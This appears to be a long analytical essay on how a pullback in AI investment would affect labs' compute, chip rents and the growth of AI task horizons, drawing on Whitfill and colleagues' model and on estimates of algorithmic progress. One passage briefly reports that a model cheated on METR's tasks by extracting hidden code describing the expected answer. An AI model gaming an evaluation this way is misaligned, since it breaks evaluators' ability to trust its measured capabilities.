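A lab can cut its training compute while keeping all its chips running. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and has said that customers want more than it can supply. If the pool stops growing, every additional chip that serves customers has to come from training, research or the company's own use of Claude.

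In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion of its compute budget on serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. If the total had been fixed and the cost of serving customers had doubled, the amount left for training, research and internal use would have fallen to $3.55 billion, a drop of 40%. If the cost of serving customers had tripled, the drop would have been 80%.

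Sales can grow a lot before this happens. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold in a year, while the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. The chip shortage may explain some of that gap, since a company can't spend money serving requests it lacks the capacity to handle.

SpaceX has already made a similar switch. In the spring of 2026, it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. At the end of 2025, the two sites together held about 550,000 H100-equivalents and supplied most of the compute for xAI's own models. According to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, Musk reportedly told engineers to put revenue per chip ahead of benchmark scores.

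Labs can also give training a larger share of their compute. Epoch AI thought this could let them keep increasing training compute fivefold each year for another one or two years, even as their total compute grew more slowly. If a pullback began because customers were leaving, a lab would also have spare chips for research, provided it could still pay for them.

Switching chips from training to answering users' questions is easier than the reverse. Small, scattered groups of chips can answer questions, but a large training run needs many thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. In November 2026, Musk said that rents for large connected clusters were rising while rents for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips were falling, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026). He was trying to rent out both kinds, so his account may be too favorable, but rents would probably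 diverge this way if small clusters were a poor substitute for large ones in training.

### How much compute other users could release

A leading lab could keep adding computing power while the world's total stayed flat, if other users dropped out and the lab could afford their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the frontier labs inside Google and Meta had roughly another 15%. That leaves 55% to 65% for everything else, which likely includes smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

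If half of that remainder came up for rent and OpenAI and Anthropic took all of it, their combined share would rise from about 18% to about 48%, giving them 2.7 times as much compute. This one-time gain would equal only eight or nine months of growth at their former pace of fourfold a year.

Even this is probably generous. Epoch AI warns against assuming that the rest of the market is available, and Google and Meta would be reluctant to give up chips that support their advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have probably also increased their share since 2025, which leaves less for them to absorb.

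### What a bust would do to rents

Once a company has built a data centre and filled it with chips, it is better off renting them out at any price above its running costs, which are mainly electricity, staff and repairs, than leaving them idle. If demand fell, owners would undercut one another and compute would become cheap.

One forum participant estimated that rents could fall to 20% to 30% of the level needed to recover construction costs before data centres started to go idle. They assumed that running a data centre for its whole life adds only 10% to 20% to the initial cost.

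SpaceX's plans allow a rough check of that assumption. IT之家 puts the company's planned spending at about $30 billion per gigawatt. Running a gigawatt for a year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $700 million at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over five years, electricity would cost $3.5 billion, or 12% of the construction cost. Staff and repairs would add to that, so 10% to 20% is reasonable.

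To break even in five years, ignoring interest, the owner would need about $6.7 billion a year in rent. Electricity costs only about a tenth of that, so an owner who could get 20% to 30% of the break-even rent would lose less by accepting it than by shutting down. The exception is a neocloud that leases its building, because its lease payments are also a running cost, at least until it renegotiates them or goes bankrupt.

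Rents could fall that far, but cheaper compute also attracts more use. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the price of AI output had fallen by nearly 60% since May and that this had increased demand for chips, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, a fall to 20% or 30% would probably require many customers to leave just as a lot of new capacity opened.

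Nothing like this had happened by the end of November 2026. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents had risen 160% since January for Nvidia's H200 chips and 35% for the older H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Kress said customers were renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price.

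The first notable price cut came in late November, when SpaceX reportedly lowered its rates for small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. It was also offering 50,000 H200s at around $5 an hour each, compared with a recent market price of $6.53, because Anthropic was reportedly not going to renew its lease on them.

CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that New Street Research saw this as SpaceX bringing small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid, rather than as a collapse. A few weeks of data from one provider cannot settle the question. High rents would be normal early in a pullback anyway, because financing would be harder to get while data centres were still full.

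### Could the sites become useless?

Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, doubts that abandoned AI data centres could be put to other uses. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, he points out that their chips are poor at general computing and storage, that the sites may last only three to five years, and that many are near cheap power and land rather than near users. If the money for training ran out, sites in places like rural Louisiana could become stranded assets, which no longer earn enough to justify their cost.

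A reader replied that distance matters less than the article suggests. A signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to start answering. Most users would not notice the extra delay, although it could matter for live translation or voice calls.

The reader's reply is convincing for sites that are already running. Greenstein is right that they would make poor ordinary data centres, but they could still run AI models for users, and rents in 2026 suggest strong demand for that. His argument applies better to unfinished sites. A building without chips or a power connection produces no compute, and finishing it would take new money.

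A site can also remain useful after its investors lose their money. Ramzanali expects insolvent neoclouds and data-centre companies to sell their assets at steep discounts, possibly in court-ordered auctions, and proposes that governments buy some for public research. A new owner paying 20 cents on the dollar could make a profit at rents that bankrupted the previous one. Legal disputes could keep some chips idle in the meantime, using up part of their short working lives.

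### What a lab could pay for from revenue

Anthropic's accounts allow an estimate of how much training and research compute its sales alone could support if outside finance stopped.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion. Covering the whole loss by cutting training, research and internal use would have reduced that spending by only 12%, from at least $5.93 billion to about $5.24 billion. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter, so no cut would have been necessary in that quarter.

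At that rate, revenue could pay for about $10.5 billion of such compute a year. H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, $10.5 billion buys 3.8 billion chip-hours, or roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP if the chips run at 30% of their peak. If a tenth of that compute went to final training runs, about the share OpenAI spent on them in 2024, Anthropic could use around 4 × 10^26 FLOP a year on them. This is 8 to 40 times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4o.

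This floor is new, so a Crash in 2025 would have done far more damage to Anthropic's research. In the first half of that year, the company had only 2% of its $1.16 billion revenue left after paying serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That left about $23 million, far too little to train a frontier model. Over the full year, it spent $7.33 billion on compute against revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026).

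The floor would also drop quickly if customers cut back. Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after partner fees, marketing and serving costs. If revenue had been 30% lower in the first half of 2026 and salaries and other costs had stayed the same, the $5.24 billion for research would have shrunk by $3.2 billion, to about $2 billion.

Savings could cover such a gap for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion, before the proceeds of its share sale. That would pay for more than three years of compute at the third-quarter rate, even with no revenue. But Anthropic has committed to expanding, and its five largest compute deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once fully delivered, more than its October revenue run rate of $81 billion. Sales could keep its research going at roughly the present level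 but could not yet pay for the planned growth.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. It plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, as much as its annualized revenue in November. If half of that compute goes to serving users, as in 2025, OpenAI would have at most $25 billion a year in revenue left for research compute, before paying any staff.

### Growth on a flat budget

Epoch AI puts the historical rate of chip improvement at about 30% a year per dollar. At that rate, a lab in a Freeze would double its compute in a little over two and a half years and increase it tenfold in almost nine. OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

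The rate varies from year to year. New AI compute installed in 2025 was 2.7 times the 2024 amount, while hyperscalers' capex grew by about 70%. Together, these figures suggest that compute per dollar improved by nearly 60%, although they don't cover exactly the same buyers. For a Freeze lasting several years, the long-run figure of 30% is safer to use.

Labs that rent their chips would not automatically get more compute per dollar as chips improve. When H100 rents rose 35% in 2026, a fixed budget for those chips bought 26% less compute than in January. If a pullback halved rents, the same budget would immediately buy twice as much compute, and after that the amount would grow only as fast as chips improved. With fewer buyers, Nvidia might have to accept lower profit margins, which would make chips cheaper immediately, but it might also spend less on designing the next ones, which could slow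 later improvement.

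## How much slower compute growth slows capability

A lab whose compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling still has more of it every year, so its models should keep improving, but more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) concludes that capability growth slows in proportion to compute growth, so if compute for research and training grows at half its former rate, the length of task that AI can complete does too.

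### How fast time horizons have grown

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the usual measurements, based on a set of software tasks that both skilled people and AI models attempt. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these results:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Late 2022 | 30 seconds |
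| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR (2026) estimates that AI time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, a figure it rounds to seven months. Growth has recently been faster. METR's chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

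The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives about the same rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months.

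The individual measurements are rough. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. On the old seven-month trend, GPT-5's 3 hours would have grown to a little over 5 hours by February 2026. That is inside the interval, so this result alone does not rule out the old trend. The evidence for a faster rate comes from the whole run of models since 2024.

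Cheating is another problem. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, which included extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. By February, METR considered its task set nearly saturated (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

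### The Whitfill model

The model has two equations. The first links time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon in minutes, C is training compute in FLOP, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is the function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. At this stage, Whitfill and colleagues assume only that F is smooth.

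The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, t is time in years, ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much faster discoveries come when a lab runs more experiments. If λ is 1, twice as many experiments produce discoveries twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β, so the better the algorithms already are, the more experiments the next 10% improvement takes.

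Now suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If A^β grows faster than E^λ, the fraction shrinks and algorithmic progress slows. If A^β grows more slowly, progress speeds up. The two therefore settle into growing at the same rate, which gives:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth here means doublings per year, so quadrupling each year counts as 2 and doubling each year counts as 1.

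The time horizon grows because both training compute and algorithms do. Let γ (gamma) be the number of times the horizon doubles when effective compute doubles once. Then:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Whitfill and colleagues assume that training runs and experiments each keep a constant share of a lab's research and training compute, E + C. In that case C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, and the two results combine into one:

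growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of (E + C)

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at steady rates. If the last equation is right, γ must also have been constant. That makes F a power law, meaning each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor at any scale. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, so doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. They take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI, which means effective compute doubles 1.95 times for each doubling of compute. If compute quadruples each year, the horizon doubles 0.454 × 1.95 × 2 ≈ 1.8 times a year, or about once every seven months. This matches METR's long-run trend, which is mildly reassuring because the two estimates came from different data.

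However, the trends alone cannot show that compute caused the longer horizons. The growth rates of any two steadily growing quantities keep a constant ratio, whether or not one drives the other. OpenAI's staff has also grown steadily, by about 60% a year, so one could link hiring to time horizons in the same way. The model assumes that compute is the driver. Whitfill and colleagues made this assumption partly to keep the equations simple, and they say that it is open to dispute.

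### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model's assumption that γ is constant is testable. If it holds, AI models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute should fall on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 suit this test because each family has several sizes trained in nearly the same way. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the Qwen models' horizons from their benchmark scores and ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. This gave them 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of training compute.

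Whitfill and colleagues then fitted lines with a single shared slope, which gave an R-squared of 0.906, meaning the fit explained about 91% of the variation. The largest models did somewhat worse than the lines predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, which left the biggest with too little for its size. To adjust for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors. This raised R-squared to 0.949.

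This is decent evidence that more training compute lengthens the horizon in a regular way, although it comes from only two families. Because the algorithms were the same within each family, the test doesn't show how algorithms improve. The claim that algorithmic progress slows when growth in experimental compute slows, which accounts for about half the predicted slowdown, remains untested.

The same data put algorithmic progress at an estimated 3.5 times a year, but with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37 times. At the top of that interval, algorithms would matter far more than compute.

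### Why harder tasks slip further

To forecast time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, then extended the estimate to 2030 using the company's spending projections, as reported by The Information. They assumed that chip performance per dollar would keep improving at the same rate. On these figures, OpenAI's compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

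With the slowdown, AI reaches a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches an 80% success rate seven years later than it would have without the slowdown.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress needed to reach them happens after it begins. A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That gap is 3.4 doublings. If it stays the same, AI will reach any given task length at 80% reliability 3.4 doublings after reaching it at 50%, and in this forecast most of those doublings happen at the slower pace.

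Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which γ falls as compute grows, so that each doubling adds less than the one before. It fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972. In this version, AI reaches 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two, because it needs more total compute to reach a given milestone and more of that compute has to come from the period of slow growth. If returns to compute are diminishing, the main forecasts understate the delay.

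The paper's dates are already outdated. OpenAI has since committed to buy about $750 billion of compute, and if it can pay for all of it, the slowdown would probably begin later than 2028. Time horizons have also grown faster than forecast. If they double every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, AI would reach one-month tasks in mid-2027, two years before the paper's no-slowdown date.

### Did compute speed up too?

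If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, then compute growth must also have sped up when the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four. A seven-month doubling time corresponds to compute growing fourfold a year. A four-month doubling time would require compute to grow about elevenfold a year.

OpenAI's compute grew much more slowly than that. By its own figures, its computing capacity roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Research and training took about three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 but only about half of its compute in 2025, which suggests that compute for research and training grew even more slowly. The comparison is rough because one share is in dollars and the other in compute. Despite the slower compute growth, the horizon of OpenAI's best models rose from 40 minutes with o1 to 3 hours with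 GPT-5 in eight months, doubling every 3.7 months.

Training compute did not speed up either. Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI discussed the trend in 2025, and Edelman thought growth had probably already fallen below its usual fivefold a year. Part of the earlier growth had come from longer training runs, and labs had little reason to lengthen them further, since waiting for better chips and algorithms would let them train faster later. Without longer runs, the growth rate was 2.5 to 3 times a year.

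GPT-5 is particularly hard to reconcile with the model because its final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. If training compute stays flat while experimental compute keeps quadrupling, the model predicts that horizons will grow at about half their usual pace, but horizons were growing faster than usual when GPT-5 was released.

Other benchmarks improved in the same way. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in October 2025 that the year's gains in mathematics and science had come "largely without the need for larger training runs". Much of the improvement probably came from training models to reason at length, which was then a new method. A new method can produce a burst of progress that the smooth curve in the Whitfill model leaves out, but it may produce less once labs have used up the easy gains.

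Anthropic's recent progress is harder to interpret. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

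METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. After allowing for that, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explained much of the speed-up.

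Tadepalli's explanation fits the Whitfill model fairly well, because the model counts experiments as well as training runs. But outsiders cannot determine whether the explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Proportionality therefore seems reasonable for 2019 to 2025 as a whole but fits poorly since 2024. Something besides the amount of compute has made horizons grow faster. The effect of a pullback depends heavily on whether that faster growth would continue during one.

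### The three scenarios

Suppose the best model succeeds half the time on tasks of 16 hours, or two working days. Reaching tasks of a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 doublings in task length. The table shows how long those doublings would take under different assumptions. Compute quadruples each year without a pullback, doubles in a Tightening, and grows 30% a year in a Freeze as chips get cheaper.

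| Scenario | Four-month doubling, all tied to compute | Seven-month doubling, all tied to compute | Four-month doubling, extra speed survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pullback | 14 months | 24 months | 14 months |
| Tightening | 27 months | 47 months | 19 months |
| Freeze | 72 months | 125 months | 25 months |
| Crash (flat compute) | No lasting progress | No lasting progress | 32 months |

The first two columns apply the Whitfill model directly. In the last column, compute explains only the old seven-month trend, and whatever has sped up progress since 2024 continues undiminished without more compute.

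Under a Freeze, this assumption makes the difference between two years and six. The last column is probably too optimistic, because the methods behind the extra speed also need experiments, and a single new method may run out of easy gains. The first column is probably too pessimistic, since compute growth did not speed up when horizon growth did. The assumption matters less under a Tightening, where horizons that now double every four months would double about every six to eight months, close to the average pace since 2019.

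These times start when compute growth changes. That may be a year or more after lenders withdraw, or sooner if labs move chips from research to paying customers. Suppose compute keeps growing at its old pace for 12 months after the money stops and then enters a Freeze. Under the first column's assumptions, one-month tasks arrive after 20 months instead of 14, a delay most people would hardly notice. One-year tasks, which are seven doublings away, arrive after eight years instead of a little over two. If a pullback seemed to do little harm at first, that would therefore be weak evidence about its later effects.

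### Progress in a Crash

In the basic model, progress eventually stops if compute does. Whitfill and colleagues also give a version in which research labour, L, contributes to better algorithms. They replace E^λ in the second equation with (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ, where α (alpha) is the weight on labour and lies between 0 and 1. The growth of the horizon becomes:

growth of Y = γ × [(1 + (λ/β)(1−α)) × growth of (E + C) + (λ/β) × α × growth of L]

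They use an α of 0.67, so labour counts for twice as much as compute in finding better algorithms. Compute still matters more overall, because it also pays for training and has been growing much faster than staff. Halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% in this version, compared with 50% in the basic one.

In a Crash with flat compute, only the last term remains. OpenAI's staff has grown by about 1.6 times a year, or 0.68 doublings. Multiplying this by 0.454 × 0.95 × 0.67 gives 0.2 doublings of the horizon per year, or one every five years. After three years, a 16-hour horizon would reach about 24 hours. Even this assumes a lab with no outside finance could keep hiring at its old rate. If it stopped hiring, this growth would also end, unless AI systems took over some of the research.

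That calculation leaves out a delay that would reduce the slowdown in the first few years. The equations give the long-run growth rate, and Whitfill and colleagues note that growth settles at that rate within months when compute is growing quickly. Settling would take much longer after compute stopped growing. A lab running the same number of experiments each year would still make discoveries, but each one would take more effort.

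In the basic model with λ equal to 1, the pace of algorithmic progress would fall to 42% of its previous level after one year of flat compute and to 19% after three. The horizon would roughly double over those three years, to about 32 hours. A lower λ would make the decline more gradual. The same effect would shorten the ten-year wait for one-month tasks in a Freeze (the table's middle column) to a little over seven years.

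For comparison, a horizon that doubled every seven months would grow about 35-fold in three years. A three-year Crash would come close to a plateau, although the best models would still improve a little. They would not get worse even if compute shrank, because labs keep the weights of the models they have trained.

### Time horizons in real work

All these figures start from benchmark tasks, which are easier than most real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a computer can score every task, few tasks involve limited resources, and none involve working with other AI agents. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

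OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The agents thus did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. At that success rate, their horizon more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. The comparison is imperfect because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved.

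Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from agents' 80% horizon, the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time. It was only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than would be expected from those benchmarks.

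A pullback delays long tasks more if the current time horizon is shorter. If the 50% horizon in real research is about 3 hours, one-month tasks are 5.8 doublings away, compared with 3.4 from a 16-hour horizon. Assuming a four-month doubling time that depends entirely on compute, a Freeze would delay one-month tasks by about eight years from the 3-hour horizon, compared with five years from the 16-hour one.

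### Forecasts for advanced AI

Sevilla and Edelman also estimated when AI would do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person. One gave 2034 as the most likely date and the other 2035, though Edelman's 90% interval ran from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Both had already allowed for somewhat slower compute growth after 2030, because larger data centres take longer to build. They thought a sharper drop in scaling could push the dates out "pretty far", but did not give an alternative year.

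The reasoning behind the 2034 date allows a rough estimate. Sevilla expected the largest training runs to use about 1,000 times as much compute in 2030 as in 2025, and perhaps 100,000 times as much by 2034. If training compute instead doubled each year from 2025, it would reach that 2034 level around 2042. If it grew 30% a year, it would get there around 2069.

Those dates depend on algorithmic progress slowing along with compute growth. Sevilla and Edelman both thought this was the most likely case, because researchers need many experiments, some of them at large scale, to find out what works. They expected that if compute growth fell to a tenth of its current speed, algorithmic progress would too. If it didn't, Edelman said, better algorithms would become by far the most important source of progress.

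## Whether better algorithms would make up the difference

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are roughly threefold a year or more. If that pace continued, it would make up for much of the compute lost in a pullback. But researchers made these estimates while compute was growing quickly, and some of the progress they measured probably came from that growth.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

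The usual approach is to collect models from different years and work out how much less training compute the newer ones needed for the same performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their errors at predicting standard texts such as Wikipedia articles. They began with a known formula for how errors fall as models grow:

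error = minimum + a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and a, b, p and q are constants. N and D then count for more each year, as if later models were larger and trained on more text than they really were. With the yearly increase that best fitted the data, the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or fell almost threefold each year.

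If this trend held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient, while compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a gain this large, and they warned that some innovations may work only at the scale of recent models. Their method also assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given time. If labs with better algorithms also use more compute, the formula can fail to separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill, who built the time-horizon model, has argued that the true rate of algorithmic progress could be up to nine times slower, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by Ho, who co-led the 2024 study.

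A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), measured what models can do instead of how well they predict text. Single benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. Like Whitfill and colleagues, they compared Llama models of different sizes, in this case from three generations, to find how much extra compute adds to a model's score. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 6 each year, with a range of 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only three Llama generations, which give estimates as different as 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1.

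The best models gained 0.55 points a year on this scale. With training compute held fixed, they would still have gained about 0.3 points a year (the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half the actual pace.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, estimated how quickly the least compute needed to match a certain score falls once one model has reached it. For models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a 16-fold fall per year using the median across score levels and about 60-fold using a weighted average. The author's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

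Catching up is easier than leading, because followers know the result is possible and can often train on the leader's output. The MIRI figure is therefore better evidence of how soon a lab that spends less could match today's best models than of how fast the best models would improve.

The rate is also very uncertain. In the full *Catch-Up* post, it ranges from 2 to 30,000 times a year depending on the score level. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable, and that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. But he agreed that threefold is too low for catching up. He predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model of September 2025 would fall about 13-fold within a year.

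| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3× (about 2× to 6×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone* | Pooled benchmark scores at the frontier | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Matching a score that another model has already reached | 16× to 60× |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) |

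Even on the favorable assumption that algorithms kept improving at their old rate through a Freeze, they would only partly make up for the lost compute. If that rate is threefold a year, effective compute would grow 1.3 × 3 = 3.9-fold a year instead of 12-fold, so it would double 55% as often as usual. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, it would double 70% as often.

### Innovations that are worth more at larger scale

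In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most single improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested, including a switch of basic design, made the model 7.9 times as efficient as one from before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other things they did not test, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

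They then trained models over a range of sizes and found a likely source for the rest. The older models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one fragment after another. Transformers, the design behind current chatbots, process all the fragments at once. As compute grew, the Transformers improved faster:

Transformer: error = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: error = 39.7 × C^−0.067

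C is training compute in FLOP, and the error leaves out the part that no model can avoid. Setting the two errors equal gives the compute with which a Transformer would match a given LSTM:

| LSTM's training compute | Transformer's compute for the same error | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP | 7× |
| 10^19 FLOP | 2 × 10^17 FLOP | 50× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 × 10^19 FLOP | 340× |

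A researcher working at the scale in the first row would have found the Transformer useful but hardly revolutionary. At the scale in the last row, it saves more than 99% of the compute, and the increase in scale alone accounts for the larger saving.

Another innovation of this kind is a change in how labs divide compute between model size and training text. Under a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a lab with 100 times as much compute would make its model 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow equally, so the same lab should increase each about tenfold. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to test it. At large scale, the waste from following the older rule increases with compute.

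At the scale of typical notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain over LSTMs of 3,360 times. The move to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7. Together, they account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally.

The exact total is very uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extends the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% but kept the measured result at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

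Another objection, from Ho, is that models improved a lot over the past year or so without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent innovations cannot easily explain. He attributes much of the improvement to better data, because labs now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data. Gains from better data might be easier to sustain during a pullback, though nobody has measured whether they also depend on scale.

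If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, part of what looks like algorithmic progress is really compute growth. On their curves, when compute grows fourfold a year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases by 47% a year without any new ideas. It increases by 21% a year in a Tightening, 8% in a Freeze, and not at all if compute stays flat. The estimate that progress would continue at half the pace on fixed compute is therefore probably too high, because *A Rosetta Stone* assumes that an innovation saves the same share of compute at every scale.

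Some innovations help at every scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls these compute-independent, and calls those that help mainly large models compute-dependent. The researchers trained models with about 50 million and 110 million weights and measured the compute-equivalent gain of several techniques, meaning how much more compute the unmodified model would have needed to do as well. A combination of three compute-independent techniques gave a gain of 3.5 times in the smaller model and 1.8 times in the larger one. Two techniques for streamlining the Transformer's comparisons between fragments of text, which the paper classes as compute-dependent, made the smaller model less efficient, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52. They made little difference in the larger model, with gains of 0.93 and 0.96.

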